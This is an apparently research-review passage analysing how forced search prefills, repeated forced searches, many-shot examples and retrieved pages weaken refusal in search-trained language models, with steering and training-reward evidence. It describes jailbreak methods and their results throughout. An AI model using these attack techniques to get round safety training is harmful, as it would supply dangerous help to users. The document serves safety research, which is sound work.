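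The harmless examples worked about as well as the harmful ones, and better on Llama models. Meaningless text also worked. Total length mattered more than the number of examples, and repeating a single harmless example was particularly effective on Llama. If text with no harmful content can work, an increase in harm after ten searches does not show that the harmful queries caused it.

The length of the search results is a weak explanation for Qwen's results. Qwen-2.5-7B lost the most from the nine extra searches in Yang and colleagues' study, but in Kim and colleagues' experiments plain text affected it only at 128,000 tokens, and ten sets of search results come to roughly 4,000. Plain text usually began to weaken refusal in the other models between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, so length could explain more of the result for Llama.

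The two experiments also differ in ways that make direct comparison uncertain. Kim and colleagues put the added text before the request, while search results come after it, inside the model's own response. Most of their tests included an instruction that encouraged harmful behavior. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the text was close to the maximum length.

Some of the difference between one search and ten may also come from the scoring. Ten harmful queries can lower the answer safety score by themselves, and the judge may overrate refusal after a single search.

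In the study, the attack that repeats a refusal before each search has the same number of searches as the marker prefill and slightly more text, but its answer safety was 12 to 21 points higher, depending on the model and search engine. The harm from ten searches therefore depends heavily on the text around them, although some of the gap could come from the judge giving credit for the ten inserted refusals.

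Instructed repeated search comes closest to testing a few extra searches under normal conditions. Qwen made about two more searches while it was free to reason and to decide when to answer, and its scores did not consistently fall. This suggests that a few extra searches do little harm by themselves, though the effect of nine extra searches could differ.

The most useful missing experiment for explaining this result is a run of ten harmless searches, although the cause makes no difference to an attacker who controls the response. The researchers could keep the harmful request, force ten queries on an unrelated subject such as gardening, and then insert the answer marker. If answer safety in Qwen fell to about 51, as it did with the harmful queries, the length of the response, the missing reasoning or the forced ending would be enough to explain the result. If it stayed near 73, as after one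 forced search, the likely cause would be the content of the queries and their results.

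## What training and internal measurements show about the cause

Yang and colleagues give three explanations for why forced searching works: refusal training and search training taught the model conflicting habits, the retrieved text steers the answer, and several rounds of harmful results may weaken refusal, as a long run of bad examples does in a many-shot jailbreak. They tested only the first, mainly by looking at queries. Search training does seem to make forced queries more harmful, but an instruction-tuned model with no search training loses about as much refusal and answer safety as a search-trained model when its response has to begin with a search.

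### Harmful text in the response

The evidence that retrieved text steers the answer comes from reading the responses. After a search, the models often wrote that they would now give the steps based on the information provided, or that the results lacked specifics and they would search for more. But a model can also attribute to its search results something it learned in pretraining, so these sentences don't establish where the content came from. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation in the first version of their paper. They did not measure how much harmful content came from the results, or how often the models rejected harmful material they had retrieved.

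Their scores give some reason for doubt. The live web should offer more harmful detail than an old copy of Wikipedia, yet answers were about equally safe with either. The longer agreement prefill also made answers about as unsafe as the search marker did, without forcing a search.

The many-shot explanation is specific to repeated search. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and then asks the real question. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. The effect of *n* examples followed a power law:

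$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful response}\mid n \text{ examples})\big] = Cn^{-\alpha}+K$$

The left-hand side gets smaller as the harmful response gets more likely. Going from one example to ten shrinks the first term on the right by the same factor as going from ten to a hundred. A few examples can therefore make a harmful answer more likely even when they are too few to produce one. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same relationship in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is close in size to the models in the search study.

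Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) attributes the effect to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its parameters. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) provides some internal evidence for a gradual shift of this kind. It reports that harmful examples move the model's internal state away from the region associated with refusal, and that the size of the shift depends on the number of examples.

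Ten searches only loosely resemble many-shot jailbreaking. Each many-shot example contains a harmful question and a full, compliant answer, whereas a search call contains a query and retrieved passages that may be harmless. Ten is also near the low end of the range that Anil and colleagues tested. However, they found that adding a second jailbreak made the attack work with fewer examples, and in forced repeated search the prefill has already replaced the opening refusal.

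The share of harmful examples matters as well as their number. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested models that accept images, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5. The attack succeeded more often as the share of harmful examples grew, and harmless examples made it succeed less often. If searches have the same effect, a model whose later queries turn harmless should lose less answer safety over extra searches. Llama's queries turned safer, and with the marker prefill and local search it lost less answer safety than Qwen over the nine extra searches. That fits the explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways, so this is a weak test.

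### What search training rewards

Yang and colleagues mainly blame the conflict between the two kinds of training. They argue that when a response has to start with a search, the model follows its habit of writing whatever query finds the answer.

The training questions came from two public collections of factual questions. HotpotQA supplied about 91,000 that require facts from more than one article, and Natural Questions supplied about 307,000. A program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and calculated a reward. In the revision, a correct and well-formed answer earns 1.0, and a wrong answer earns 0.3 if the search results contained the right one. Both values fit a formula that Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tested. With a weight of 0.2 for format and 0.1 for retrieval,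 their formula gives:

| Final answer | Markers in the right format | Results contained the right answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Does not matter | 1.0 |
| Correct | No | Does not matter | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Yes | Yes | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Yes | No | 0.2 |
| Wrong | No | Does not matter | 0 |

Suppose the question is who won Mexico's 2018 presidential election. A model that retrieves a page naming López Obrador but gives another name scores 0.3, and one that gives his name scores 1.0. The scoring program checks only the answer, the markers and whether the right name appears in the results, not whether a query could help someone do harm. A refusal scores no higher than a wrong answer.

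The first version describes a simpler reward that depends only on the final answer. Since both versions report the same scores for the original models, it is unclear which reward was used to train them, but neither reward depends on harm. The difference may also matter little. Jin and colleagues found that the retrieval bonus did not consistently improve performance, because rewarding the answer already taught the model to write effective queries. The same study shows that search habits closely follow the reward. When the search engine returned random text during training, the model learned to avoid searching.

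A reward that ignores harm explains why search training would not teach safe searching, but it does not by itself show that the training makes searching less safe. Yang and colleagues also say that the training rewards queries that mirror the request, but no part of the reward compares the two. Such a query earns a reward only if it helps to find the answer, and it is often a poor query for questions with several steps. In their own example about Mexico, the model did better by first asking about a politician's party.

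The group measured mirroring by using a model to turn the request and the first query into vectors and calculating their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Forcing a search raised the similarity from 0.62 to 0.86 in Qwen and from 0.79 to 0.91 in Llama. All four measurements come from search-trained models, so they show the effect of the trigger. Showing that search training taught the mirroring would require the same measurement for the instruction-tuned models under the same trigger.

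Other training with rewards that don't account for harm has not weakened refusal. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen models trained with rewards for solving mathematics problems or writing working code. The models were at least as safe after this training as before on about 1,400 unsafe prompts from five collections.

Cho and colleagues also derived a limit on how much such training can change safety. They treat training as making each possible response *r* more or less common according to its chance of success *g*(*r*), with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model. If *s*(*r*) is the chance that a response is safe, the change in average safety on a given prompt is at most

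$$\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w(r)=e^{\,g(r)/\beta}.$$

The covariance is zero when success and safety are unrelated. It is also zero if a harmful prompt earns the same reward however the model responds, because *w* is then the same for every response. By this reasoning, search training should not affect how the model responds to harmful requests. Without an attack, the refusal score barely changes after search training with local search, going from 91.8 to 92.5 for Qwen and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama.

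However, the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. A habit of writing direct queries, learned on factual questions, can carry over to harmful requests. Cho and colleagues tested models with no search engine and no forced opening, so their experiments would not have revealed such a habit.

### How queries change during training

The most direct evidence that search training changes queries comes from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Yang and colleagues followed Qwen and Llama over 200 steps of training. They measured how many of 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions each checkpoint answered correctly, and how safe its queries were when they forced a search. In both models, question-answering improved while search safety fell. The decline began as early as 50 steps into training, according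 to the abstract of *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* on the ICML website.

The researchers forced every copy of the model to search, so the trigger cannot explain the decline. But they tracked only queries over time, not refusals or the safety of answers. They also describe the two trends as a trade-off between accuracy and safety. The curves alone cannot establish this, because any two things that change steadily during training will look linked. Adding a penalty for queries that leaned toward harm did not reduce accuracy, so any trade-off is avoidable.

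The decline depended partly on the training algorithm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in a response, and credits each token by how far the actual reward exceeds that prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several responses to the same question and credits every token in a response by how far that response's reward exceeds the group's average. When forced to search, GRPO models wrote queries that were less safe on average than those of PPO models, and both wrote queries that were less safe than those of the instruction-tuned models.

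Yang and colleagues suggest that GRPO is worse because it credits all tokens equally, which more strongly reinforces responses that copy the request. They did not test this, and the arithmetic does not clearly favor it. With the PPO settings in their first version, and leaving aside the penalty for drift, the credit for token *t* is

$$A_t = R - V_t,$$

where *R* is the final reward and *V*<sub>t</sub> is the reward predicted just before that token. Suppose the prediction is 0.4 before a good query and 0.9 once the results arrive, and the answer is correct. The query then gets a credit of 0.6 and the answer only 0.1. PPO can therefore single out a successful query for reinforcement, while GRPO spreads the credit evenly.

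The GRPO runs also used a different learning rate and allowed more searches per question. Training with more searches could itself teach a model to keep searching. With one run for each combination, the results show that these GRPO models were worse, but not that the algorithm was the cause.

### Directions inside the model

To see what changes inside the models, Yang and colleagues looked at their activations, the long lists of numbers with which a model represents each token at each of its layers. They compared two sets of responses at the marker that opens a search, just before the model writes its query. They averaged the activations in each set, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the difference to length 1:

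$$d=\frac{\bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-}}{\lVert \bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-}\rVert}$$

Comparing the model's activations on two sets of requests gives a direction in the space of activations, which should correspond to the difference between the sets if they differ mainly in one respect. The group found a request direction by comparing harmful requests with ordinary ones, with a search forced for both. They found a trigger direction by comparing harmful requests with a forced search to harmful requests without one, where the model had refused and then written a harmless query.

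The directions were found using 600 harmful requests and tested on another 271. All the directions came from the instruction-tuned models, before any search training.

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*d*. If the queries change in the expected way, the direction influences them and is not just a by-product. The group tried various layers and values of α under a forced search. These results include the most effective setting for each model:

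| | α | Search safety | Queries scoring at least 75, out of 267 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no steering | 0 | 36.1 | 78 |
| Qwen, trigger direction | +2 | 64.5 | 158 |
| Qwen, trigger direction | +1 | 43.4 | 99 |
| Qwen, trigger direction | −1 | 29.8 | 67 |
| Llama, no steering | 0 | 27.6 | 57 |
| Llama, request direction | +2 | 54.5 | 132 |
| Llama, request direction | −2 | 18.8 | 38 |

Stronger steering made Qwen's queries safer, and steering in the opposite direction made both models' queries less safe. Random interference with the activations would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The best scores somewhat overstate how well steering works, because the researchers chose them from many settings. For example, steering Qwen four layers later raised its search safety only to 41.8. Even with the best settings, 109 of Qwen's queries and 135 of Llama's still scored below 75.

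Steering mostly changed how Qwen's queries framed the request. After steering, about 22% of the queries concerned the legal consequences of the act, 17% its ethical implications and 5% how to prevent it. These queries resemble those Qwen often wrote after its own refusals.

Earlier research by Arditi and others found a direction that controls refusal. In Qwen, the trigger direction is nearly orthogonal to it, so moving along one barely changes the position along the other. Steering along the refusal direction scored 66.5, slightly higher than steering along the trigger direction, but it did so by making the model write refusals instead of search queries. Qwen therefore seems to represent whether to refuse separately from what to search for, which would help explain why it wrote harmful queries even after the researchers inserted a refusal.

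There is less evidence for this separation in Llama. The group could not calculate a trigger direction for Llama because, without an attack, the model usually refused and did not search. Llama's best result came from the request direction, which in Qwen overlapped considerably with refusal (cosine similarity of 0.55 at one layer).

The group then measured how far the search-trained models had moved along these directions by projecting the activations at the start of the first query onto them. As training went on, the activations in the later layers moved toward the harmful end, until they lay more than 2.5 times as far toward it as those of the instruction-tuned models. Yang and colleagues conclude that search training shifts queries along a harmful direction that the model already had, rather than creating a new one.

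The ratio in this measurement depends on where zero lies, so a factor of 2.5 does not mean that the queries are 2.5 times as harmful. Positions of 2 and 5 differ by a factor of 2.5, but measured from a zero point ten units lower, they would be 12 and 15, which differ by a factor of only 1.25. The projections also come from layer 28 in Qwen and layer 24 in Llama, while steering worked best at layers 14 and 20, so the steering results do not show that movement in the later layers affects the queries.

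The revision defines the positive end of each direction as the harmful one, so adding the direction should have made queries less safe, but it made them safer. The revision may have reversed a sign in its definitions or in its table, but it does not explain the mismatch, which leaves some doubt about which end the trained models moved toward. The group's reading is plausible because search safety fell over the same training.

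### The same trigger without search training

A forced search can reduce safety through the trigger, which works on any model that can write a query, and through habits the model learned in search training. To separate these effects, researchers must also force a search in the instruction-tuned model. The revision gives scores for this test in a table about its proposed defense, in a column whose heading means "no mitigation". The caption identifies the column as the instruction-tuned model under a forced search, though the heading alone could easily suggest a search-trained model without the defense.

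The other results support the caption. The column lists search safety scores of 37.0 for Qwen and 22.5 for Llama. In the steering experiments, the instruction-tuned models scored 36.1 for Qwen and 27.6 for Llama before any steering. The search-trained models scored lower with either prefill that leads straight into a search, at 21.5 to 29.4 for Qwen and 11.4 to 14.3 for Llama.

The table below sets those scores beside the search-trained models' scores with web search and the marker prefill.

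| | Instruction-tuned, left alone | Instruction-tuned, forced search | Search-trained, left alone | Search-trained, forced search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal score | 95.8 | 75.3 | 91.1 | 78.1 |
| Qwen, answer safety | 95.0 | 74.8 | 91.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen, search safety | not given | 37.0 | 64.7 | 28.4 |
| Llama, refusal score | 98.8 | 79.2 | 97.2 | 75.5 |
| Llama, answer safety | 97.2 | 78.1 | 96.2 | 75.0 |
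| Llama, search safety | not given | 22.5 | 37.5 | 11.4 |

Forcing a search lowered the instruction-tuned models' refusal and answer safety by about 20 points each. With the search forced, the search-trained Qwen model refused slightly more than the instruction-tuned one, and its answers were equally safe. The search-trained Llama model scored 3.7 points lower on refusal and 3.1 points lower on answer safety, differences small enough to be due to chance. The search-trained models scored clearly lower only on their queries, by 8.6 and 11.1 points.

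The revision does not state which wording or search engine it used for the instruction-tuned models, and this affects the comparison. If it used the sentence prefill with web search, the search-trained models' answers were less safe by 12.7 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Llama. If the scores are averages over the two instructions and the two direct prefills, the gap in answer safety almost disappears. With web search, the search-trained models average 73.2 for Qwen and 79.9 for Llama, against 74.8 and 78.1 for the instruction-tuned models. The search-trained scores also come from models trained with PPO. With GRPO, the gap in query safety is probably wider, and the gap in answer safety may be too.

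So the revision's claim that all three measures fall further in search-trained models has good support only for queries. Even there, the headline figures are too large. The revision reports that search safety falls by up to 68.6% in Qwen and 69.6% in Llama "relative to" the instruction-tuned models. Those percentages match a different comparison, between a search-trained model under attack and the same model left alone:

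$$\frac{72.3-22.7}{72.3}=68.6\% \qquad\qquad \frac{37.5-11.4}{37.5}=69.6\%$$

These falls combine the effect of the trigger with any effect of the training, and the Llama figure starts from an average over only 21 queries. Compared with the instruction-tuned models under a forced search, the lowest score is 42% lower for Qwen (21.5 against 37.0) and 49% lower for Llama (11.4 against 22.5). These reductions may still be too high, because they use whichever prefill lowered the score most.

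A similar problem affects the results for successive queries. The revision reports that during forced repeated search, Qwen's queries were less safe than the instruction-tuned model's at all ten positions. The first version describes the same plots in nearly the same words, but compares the queries with those of the search-trained model without the trigger. If only the label changed, the plots again show the effect of the trigger and cannot show that search training made the queries less safe.

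Search training may also make a model more persistent, which an average score for its queries would not show. In the group's illustration, the instruction-tuned Qwen model makes one safe search after the trigger and stops, while the search-trained model makes three harmful ones. The available counts also suggest greater persistence. The steering experiments recorded 267 queries for 271 requests to the instruction-tuned Qwen model, or about one each, while the search-trained model averaged nearly two. But the instruction-tuned Llama model also has 267 recorded queries, so the researchers may have scored only the first query of each response.

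When a model is forced to search once, search training probably makes its queries more harmful and perhaps more numerous, but most of the damage to refusal and answers would occur without that training. Forced repeated search might be different, because a model that has learned to build on its results can do so more often over ten searches. The revision scored refusal and answers under that attack only for search-trained models. Forcing instruction-tuned models to search ten times would show how much of the additional harm depends on search training.

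## Experiments that compare models with and without search

Several research groups have given the same harmful requests to models with and without search. None of them prefilled search calls or made a model search ten times, so their results cannot confirm the main study's. But they show how search results affect refusal in ordinary use and give some evidence about where the harmful details in an answer come from. Text on the same subject as a harmful request often makes a harmful answer more likely, even if the text is harmless. The effect varies greatly between models and is strong in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model Yang and colleagues studied most closely.

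### Harmful rates with and without search

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared up to four versions of each model. The first answered from memory. For the second, a program always searched with the user's request as the query and added three Wikipedia passages to the prompt. The third was an agent that chose whether to search, wrote its own queries and could make at most three search calls. For the two smallest models, the researchers also trained the agent to search, using PPO and the method of Jin and colleagues.

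Another language model labeled each response safe or unsafe. The harmful rates below are for StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests:

| | No search | Results always added | Agent | Search-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% | not tested |
| Mistral-NeMo 8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% | not tested |

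Qwen 7B gave harmful answers almost twice as often when it could search, and more than three times as often when it always received results. The version with results always added is the closest of the four to a forced first search, since the query is the harmful request itself and the model cannot skip the search. Unlike in a forced search, the results arrive before the response begins, so the model can still open with a refusal, but it still gave a harmful answer about half the time. Search results can therefore weaken refusal without a prefill, although the prompt also told the model to use the documents, which may have encouraged it to answer.

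Qwen 14B was no more harmful as an agent than without search. On a second collection of 919 requests, its harmful rates were again similar, at 11.8% as an agent and 10.5% without search. But its rate roughly doubled on both collections when it always received search results. Some of its safety as an agent must have come from choosing when to search and what to search for, and a forced search removes at least the choice of when. In the main study, too, a forced search weakened refusal in a 14B Qwen model.

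*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) also found that retrieval reduced refusals less in larger models. The study measured how often Gemma models of four sizes refused harmful tasks from the SafeArena benchmark, with and without access to Wikipedia. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, refused 82% of the tasks without retrieval and 24% with it. The largest, with 27 billion, refused 91% without retrieval and 70% with it.

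Search made little difference to requests already disguised to get past refusal, because the model refused few of them even without search. Zhan and colleagues report that on 500 such requests, Qwen 7B had a harmful rate of 81.7% without search and 83.9% as a search agent.

### Whether harmful queries cause harmful answers

Zhan and colleagues also grouped the agents' responses by whether they involved no search, only safe queries, or at least one unsafe query. On the two collections of undisguised requests, responses with no search were harmful least often and responses with an unsafe query were harmful most often. Across the agents, the correlation between this kind of search behavior and harmful output was 0.75 (p = 0.01).

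The correlation does not show that the queries caused the harm. Suppose a model is willing to help with 20 of 100 harmful requests. For those 20, it writes a harmful query and then a harmful answer, and it would have written the same answer without searching. It refuses the other 80 without searching. Every harmful query would then come with a harmful answer, but only because the model's willingness to help led to both.

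The correlation of 0.75 is also less reliable than it looks. Its p-value of 0.01 implies about ten data points, so it was probably calculated from group averages rather than thousands of separate responses. The same language model judged both the queries and the answers, so any subject it judges too strictly would inflate the correlation.

Comparing versions of a model gives better evidence of cause, because the requests stay the same and only the access to search changes. The comparison shows that search made Qwen 7B more harmful overall, but not that the wording of the queries was responsible. Blocking the unsafe queries lowered the harmful rate only slightly, so these queries may mostly be a sign that the model has already begun to comply.

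If harmful queries are partly a symptom, search safety can fall sharply without answer safety falling as much. The main study's results after one forced search show this pattern.

### Two training algorithms with opposite results

Training Qwen 7B to search with PPO raised its harmful rate on StrongREJECT from 27.3% to 36.3%. The trained agent searched more often, on 68.6% of the StrongREJECT requests, and a larger share of its responses included unsafe queries.

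The actual increase may be smaller than these figures. On 192 responses, Zhan and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels 89.1% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 94.3% of the time. When they had Claude regrade the Qwen 7B agents, the harmful rate rose from 35.4% to 40.6%, an increase of 5.2 points instead of 9.0. On the collection of 919 requests, it rose by only 2.5 points. These results agree with the main study's comparison of forced searches, in which search training damaged answers much less than the search itself did.

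The same researchers trained another Qwen 7B agent with GRPO, and it became safer:

| Qwen 7B agent | StrongREJECT | 919 mixed requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before search training | 27.3% | 29.1% | 83.9% |
| Trained with PPO | 36.3% | 32.4% | 87.3% |
| Trained with GRPO | 20.0% | 23.0% | 78.8% |

This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' claim that GRPO does more damage than PPO. The GRPO agent's safety also did not come with worse searching, since it answered factual questions about as accurately as the PPO agent on two benchmarks and slightly more accurately on a third.

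Zhan and colleagues allowed three searches per question with both algorithms, while Yang and colleagues allowed more with GRPO. Because their GRPO training was unstable, Yang and colleagues also added a penalty that discouraged the model from making certain tokens less likely, and raised the penalty for drifting away from the original model (from 0.01 to 0.05). The higher drift penalty should preserve more of the original refusal training.

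Still, a penalty for drift can at best keep the agent as it was, so it doesn't explain why this agent became less harmful. The agent seems to have learned to refuse more. On StrongREJECT, the average helpfulness of its safe responses fell from 2.19 to 1.96, on a scale where 1 is a bare refusal and 4 is a full answer. The reward for correct answers doesn't obviously explain this either.

The groups also measured different things. Yang and colleagues forced a search and scored the queries, while Zhan and colleagues let the agent refuse and scored the answers. Both results could be correct, because a model could become more likely to refuse but also write worse queries when forced to search. But the results together give little reason to think GRPO is generally the more dangerous algorithm.

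### Fetching a page and then answering

In most of these experiments, the model's query determines what it reads, which makes it hard to separate the effect of searching from the effect of the text. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) avoided this problem in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* by choosing the pages for the model. They collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and gave the model a page's address along with the request, so it could fetch the page without writing a query.

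They tested eight open models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded each response from 1, a full refusal, to 5, full compliance. The averages were:

| How the page reached the model | Mean harm (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Fetched by the model after it read the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Fetched by the model one turn before the harmful request | 2.44 |

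Pasting the page into the prompt accounts for 0.67 of the total 0.86-point rise in score, so most of the increase came from having the page rather than from fetching it. The share of responses scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% when the model fetched one after the request.

These averages probably understate the effect on dangerous requests. A quarter of the requests asked for copyrighted text, which the models often supplied from memory, so these requests averaged 3.14 even without a fetched page. Excluding them, the averages would be roughly 1.4 without a fetched page and 2.5 with one.

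Nawal and colleagues call the difference between 2.66 and 2.44 commitment bias. A model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on the request by fetching a page. It refuses more often if it fetched the same page in the previous turn, before the user had asked for anything harmful. The difference appeared in seven of the eight models. In the Qwen family, it shrank with size, from 0.41 points in the 3B model to 0.21 in the 32B model.

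There are other possible explanations, since fetching the page earlier also adds a turn to the conversation and puts some distance between the page and the answer. The researchers tested these with six models and the pages that gave the most help with the harmful act:

| Order of the conversation | Mean harm |
|---|---|
| Harmful request and fetch in one turn | 2.95 |
| A greeting, then harmful request and fetch in one turn | 2.85 |
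| Fetch, then harmful request | 2.66 |
| Fetch, one unrelated question, then harmful request | 2.55 |
| Fetch, two unrelated questions, then harmful request | 2.53 |

The greeting adds a turn but leaves the fetch tied to the harmful request. It lowered harm only about a third as much as fetching the page earlier did. Distance also mattered less than whether the fetch came before the request. Timing therefore seems to have its own effect, though a modest one on a five-point scale.

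The fetch in this experiment resembles an instructed first search, because the system prompt told the models to make the tool call their first action. A model that followed this instruction fetched the page instead of refusing at its first opportunity, but it began a new message after the page arrived and could refuse at the start of it. In Yang and colleagues' search loop, the results are inserted into a response that has already begun. Commitment bias could therefore be stronger there, and each of ten forced searches might add to it, but Nawal and colleagues tested only one fetch.

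### Imported and activated harm

The obvious explanation for these results is that the model finds a page with dangerous information and passes the information on. Another possibility is that the model already has the information from pretraining, and a page on the subject makes it more willing to share what refusal training had taught it to withhold. Removing dangerous pages from the search results should prevent the harm if it comes mostly from the pages, but if it comes mostly from what the model already knows, harmless pages can do the same damage.

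*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) provides clear evidence that some harmful content comes from the retrieved documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser wrote 346 harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia and tested five open models on them. Each model answered with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same subject that did not contain it, and with unrelated documents. All five models were most harmful when they had the document that contained the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B gave the specific harmful information for 15.9% of the questions with no documents and for 82.9% with that document. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 6.4% and 41.3%.

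But dangerous pages are rare in ordinary search results, so they cannot account for most harmful answers. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, gave 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, each with five Wikipedia paragraphs. For 94.7% of the questions, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of the questions without the paragraphs. With them, it did so 7.9% of the time when the paragraphs were safe and 31.5% of the time when at least one was not. The share of its unsafe responses that followed safe paragraphs was therefore

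$$\frac{0.947\times 0.079}{0.947\times 0.079+0.053\times 0.315}\approx 82\%.$$

An unsafe paragraph made a harmful answer about four times as likely, but most harmful answers followed safe paragraphs because those were much more common.

Only some of that 82% is activated harm. An and colleagues read a sample of these responses and found that some contained the model's own knowledge, despite an instruction to use only the documents. In others, the model put harmless facts from the documents to a harmful use. For example, it turned a page about a police method into advice on avoiding that method. The researchers also counted a paragraph as unsafe only if two automatic judges agreed, so they may have counted some useful details as safe.

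Nawal and colleagues also tested whether fetching pages increased harm even when the pages argued against the harmful act, as safety warnings and fact-checks do. They rated each page from 1 (opposes the act) to 5 (directly enables it). The average harm of the models' responses was 1.80 with no page, 2.25 with opposing pages, and 2.91 with enabling pages. In one case, Qwen 14B refused to write a threatening message without a page, but wrote a detailed one after fetching a page that only told staff how to evacuate and report such a threat.

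They describe the rise in harm, *ΔH*, as the sum of three effects:

$$\Delta H=\alpha+\beta B+\gamma s$$

Here *B* is 1 if the model fetched the page after the harmful request and 0 if it fetched the page a turn earlier, and *s* goes from 0 for an opposing page to 1 for an enabling one. The averages give β = 0.22 for commitment bias and γ = 0.66 for the difference between opposing and enabling pages. Opposing pages fetched after the request raised harm by 0.45. Subtracting β leaves about 0.23 for α, the effect of a relevant page by itself, assuming commitment bias is as strong with opposing pages as it is on average. By this estimate, enabling content can add more harm than relevance and commitment bias together, so the study also supports imported harm. However, the pages also differed in length, source and wording, which could explain some of the 0.66.

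The effect of opposing pages was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. It was strongest in Qwen 7B and 14B, at more than 0.9 points, and absent in Gemma-3-12B.

### Evidence that the details come from the model

To find out where the harmful details came from, Nawal and colleagues examined Qwen 7B and 14B on 100 requests each. An opposing page made the response more harmful for 26 requests with the 7B model and 28 with the 14B model. GPT-4o graded the pages in these cases as if they were responses, giving average scores of 2.35 for the 7B model's pages and 1.93 for the 14B model's. The models' actual responses averaged 4.15 and 4.29, and about 90% of their three-word sequences did not appear on the page.

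The researchers also disabled each model's refusals and had it answer without the page, to see what it already knew. In the cases where both this answer and the response with the page were clearly harmful, they compared the response's vocabulary with that of the answer and the page. The response was closer to the model's own answer than to the page in 11 of 14 cases for the 7B model and 10 of 11 for the 14B model.

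The large gap in harm between the pages and the responses is good evidence that the models added something. The comparisons of wording are weaker evidence, because a paraphrase can also share few three-word sequences with its source, and two answers to the same request will naturally share words that a safety warning lacks. The samples are small, and both models belong to the same family.

Another test measured how likely each response was to begin with a typical refusal word. For half of these comparisons, the researchers left the opposing page as it was or removed it. They also tried a version of the page with neutral words in place of the terms for the harmful subject, and an unrelated page of the same length:

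| | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Opposing page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Opposing page, subject terms replaced | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Unrelated page | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Refusal largely returned when the page no longer contained the subject terms, even though it still opposed the act. This suggests that the subject triggers the loss of refusal. However, the measure counts any response that starts with "I" as a likely refusal, and a model that has just read a page may begin its response differently without being more willing to help. The sample is also unclear, because the paper describes 50 requests per model for which an opposing page had increased harm but counts only 26 and 28 such requests among the 100 it drew from.

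*RAG-Safety-Bench* provides an independent check of whether relevance alone makes models more harmful, because its documents were on the same subject as the question but had been screened to exclude the answer. Compared with no documents, the harmful rate was about the same or lower for Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, slightly higher for Phi-4, and clearly higher for Qwen-2.5-7B. In one example, Qwen refused a question without documents, but when given documents, it noted that they did not contain what the user wanted and then supplied harmful steps anyway.

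Indira Saravanan and Fraser got mostly the same results as Nawal and colleagues on the three models that both studies tested, although they conclude that activation is not a general effect, which seems to contradict the other study. Opposing pages had no effect on Gemma-3-12B, a small and unreliable effect on Llama-3.1-8B and a large effect on Qwen-2.5-7B. The averages in the earlier comparison are high partly because four of its eight models were Qwen models. The Llama result is hard to interpret because nearly half of the model's responses after fetching a page were just another tool call.

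The instructions also differed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told the models to use only the documents, which gives a model a reason to stop when the answer is missing. Even Qwen's extra harmful responses seldom contained the specific information requested. The share that did was 17.3% with documents on the subject and 15.9% without documents. Activated answers may therefore be harmful without being accurate, which is also a limitation of the main study's scores.

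Both kinds of harm probably occur in the main study, in proportions that depend on the model. Activation is strong in Qwen-2.5-7B, which would explain why its answers were about as unsafe with an old copy of Wikipedia as with the live web. There is less reason to expect the same in Llama-3.2-3B, which neither of these two studies tested.

### One document compared with many

Yu and colleagues tested whether retrieving more search results further weakens refusal in Llama-3.2-3B. One agent retrieved a single Wikipedia document with a single query, and another made four rounds of queries and retrieved ten documents in each round. The single document caused most of the decline in refusal and safety, and the additional rounds caused only small further declines.

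The same model behaved similarly in the main study, where most of its loss of refusal came with the first forced search, but the safety of its answers fell much further over the next nine. Yu and colleagues' agent could reason between rounds and decide when to answer, unlike a model under forced repeated search. The contrast is consistent with the idea that the missing reasoning or the forced ending causes some of this further drop, but Yu and colleagues used four rounds rather than ten, and the two groups used different grading criteria.

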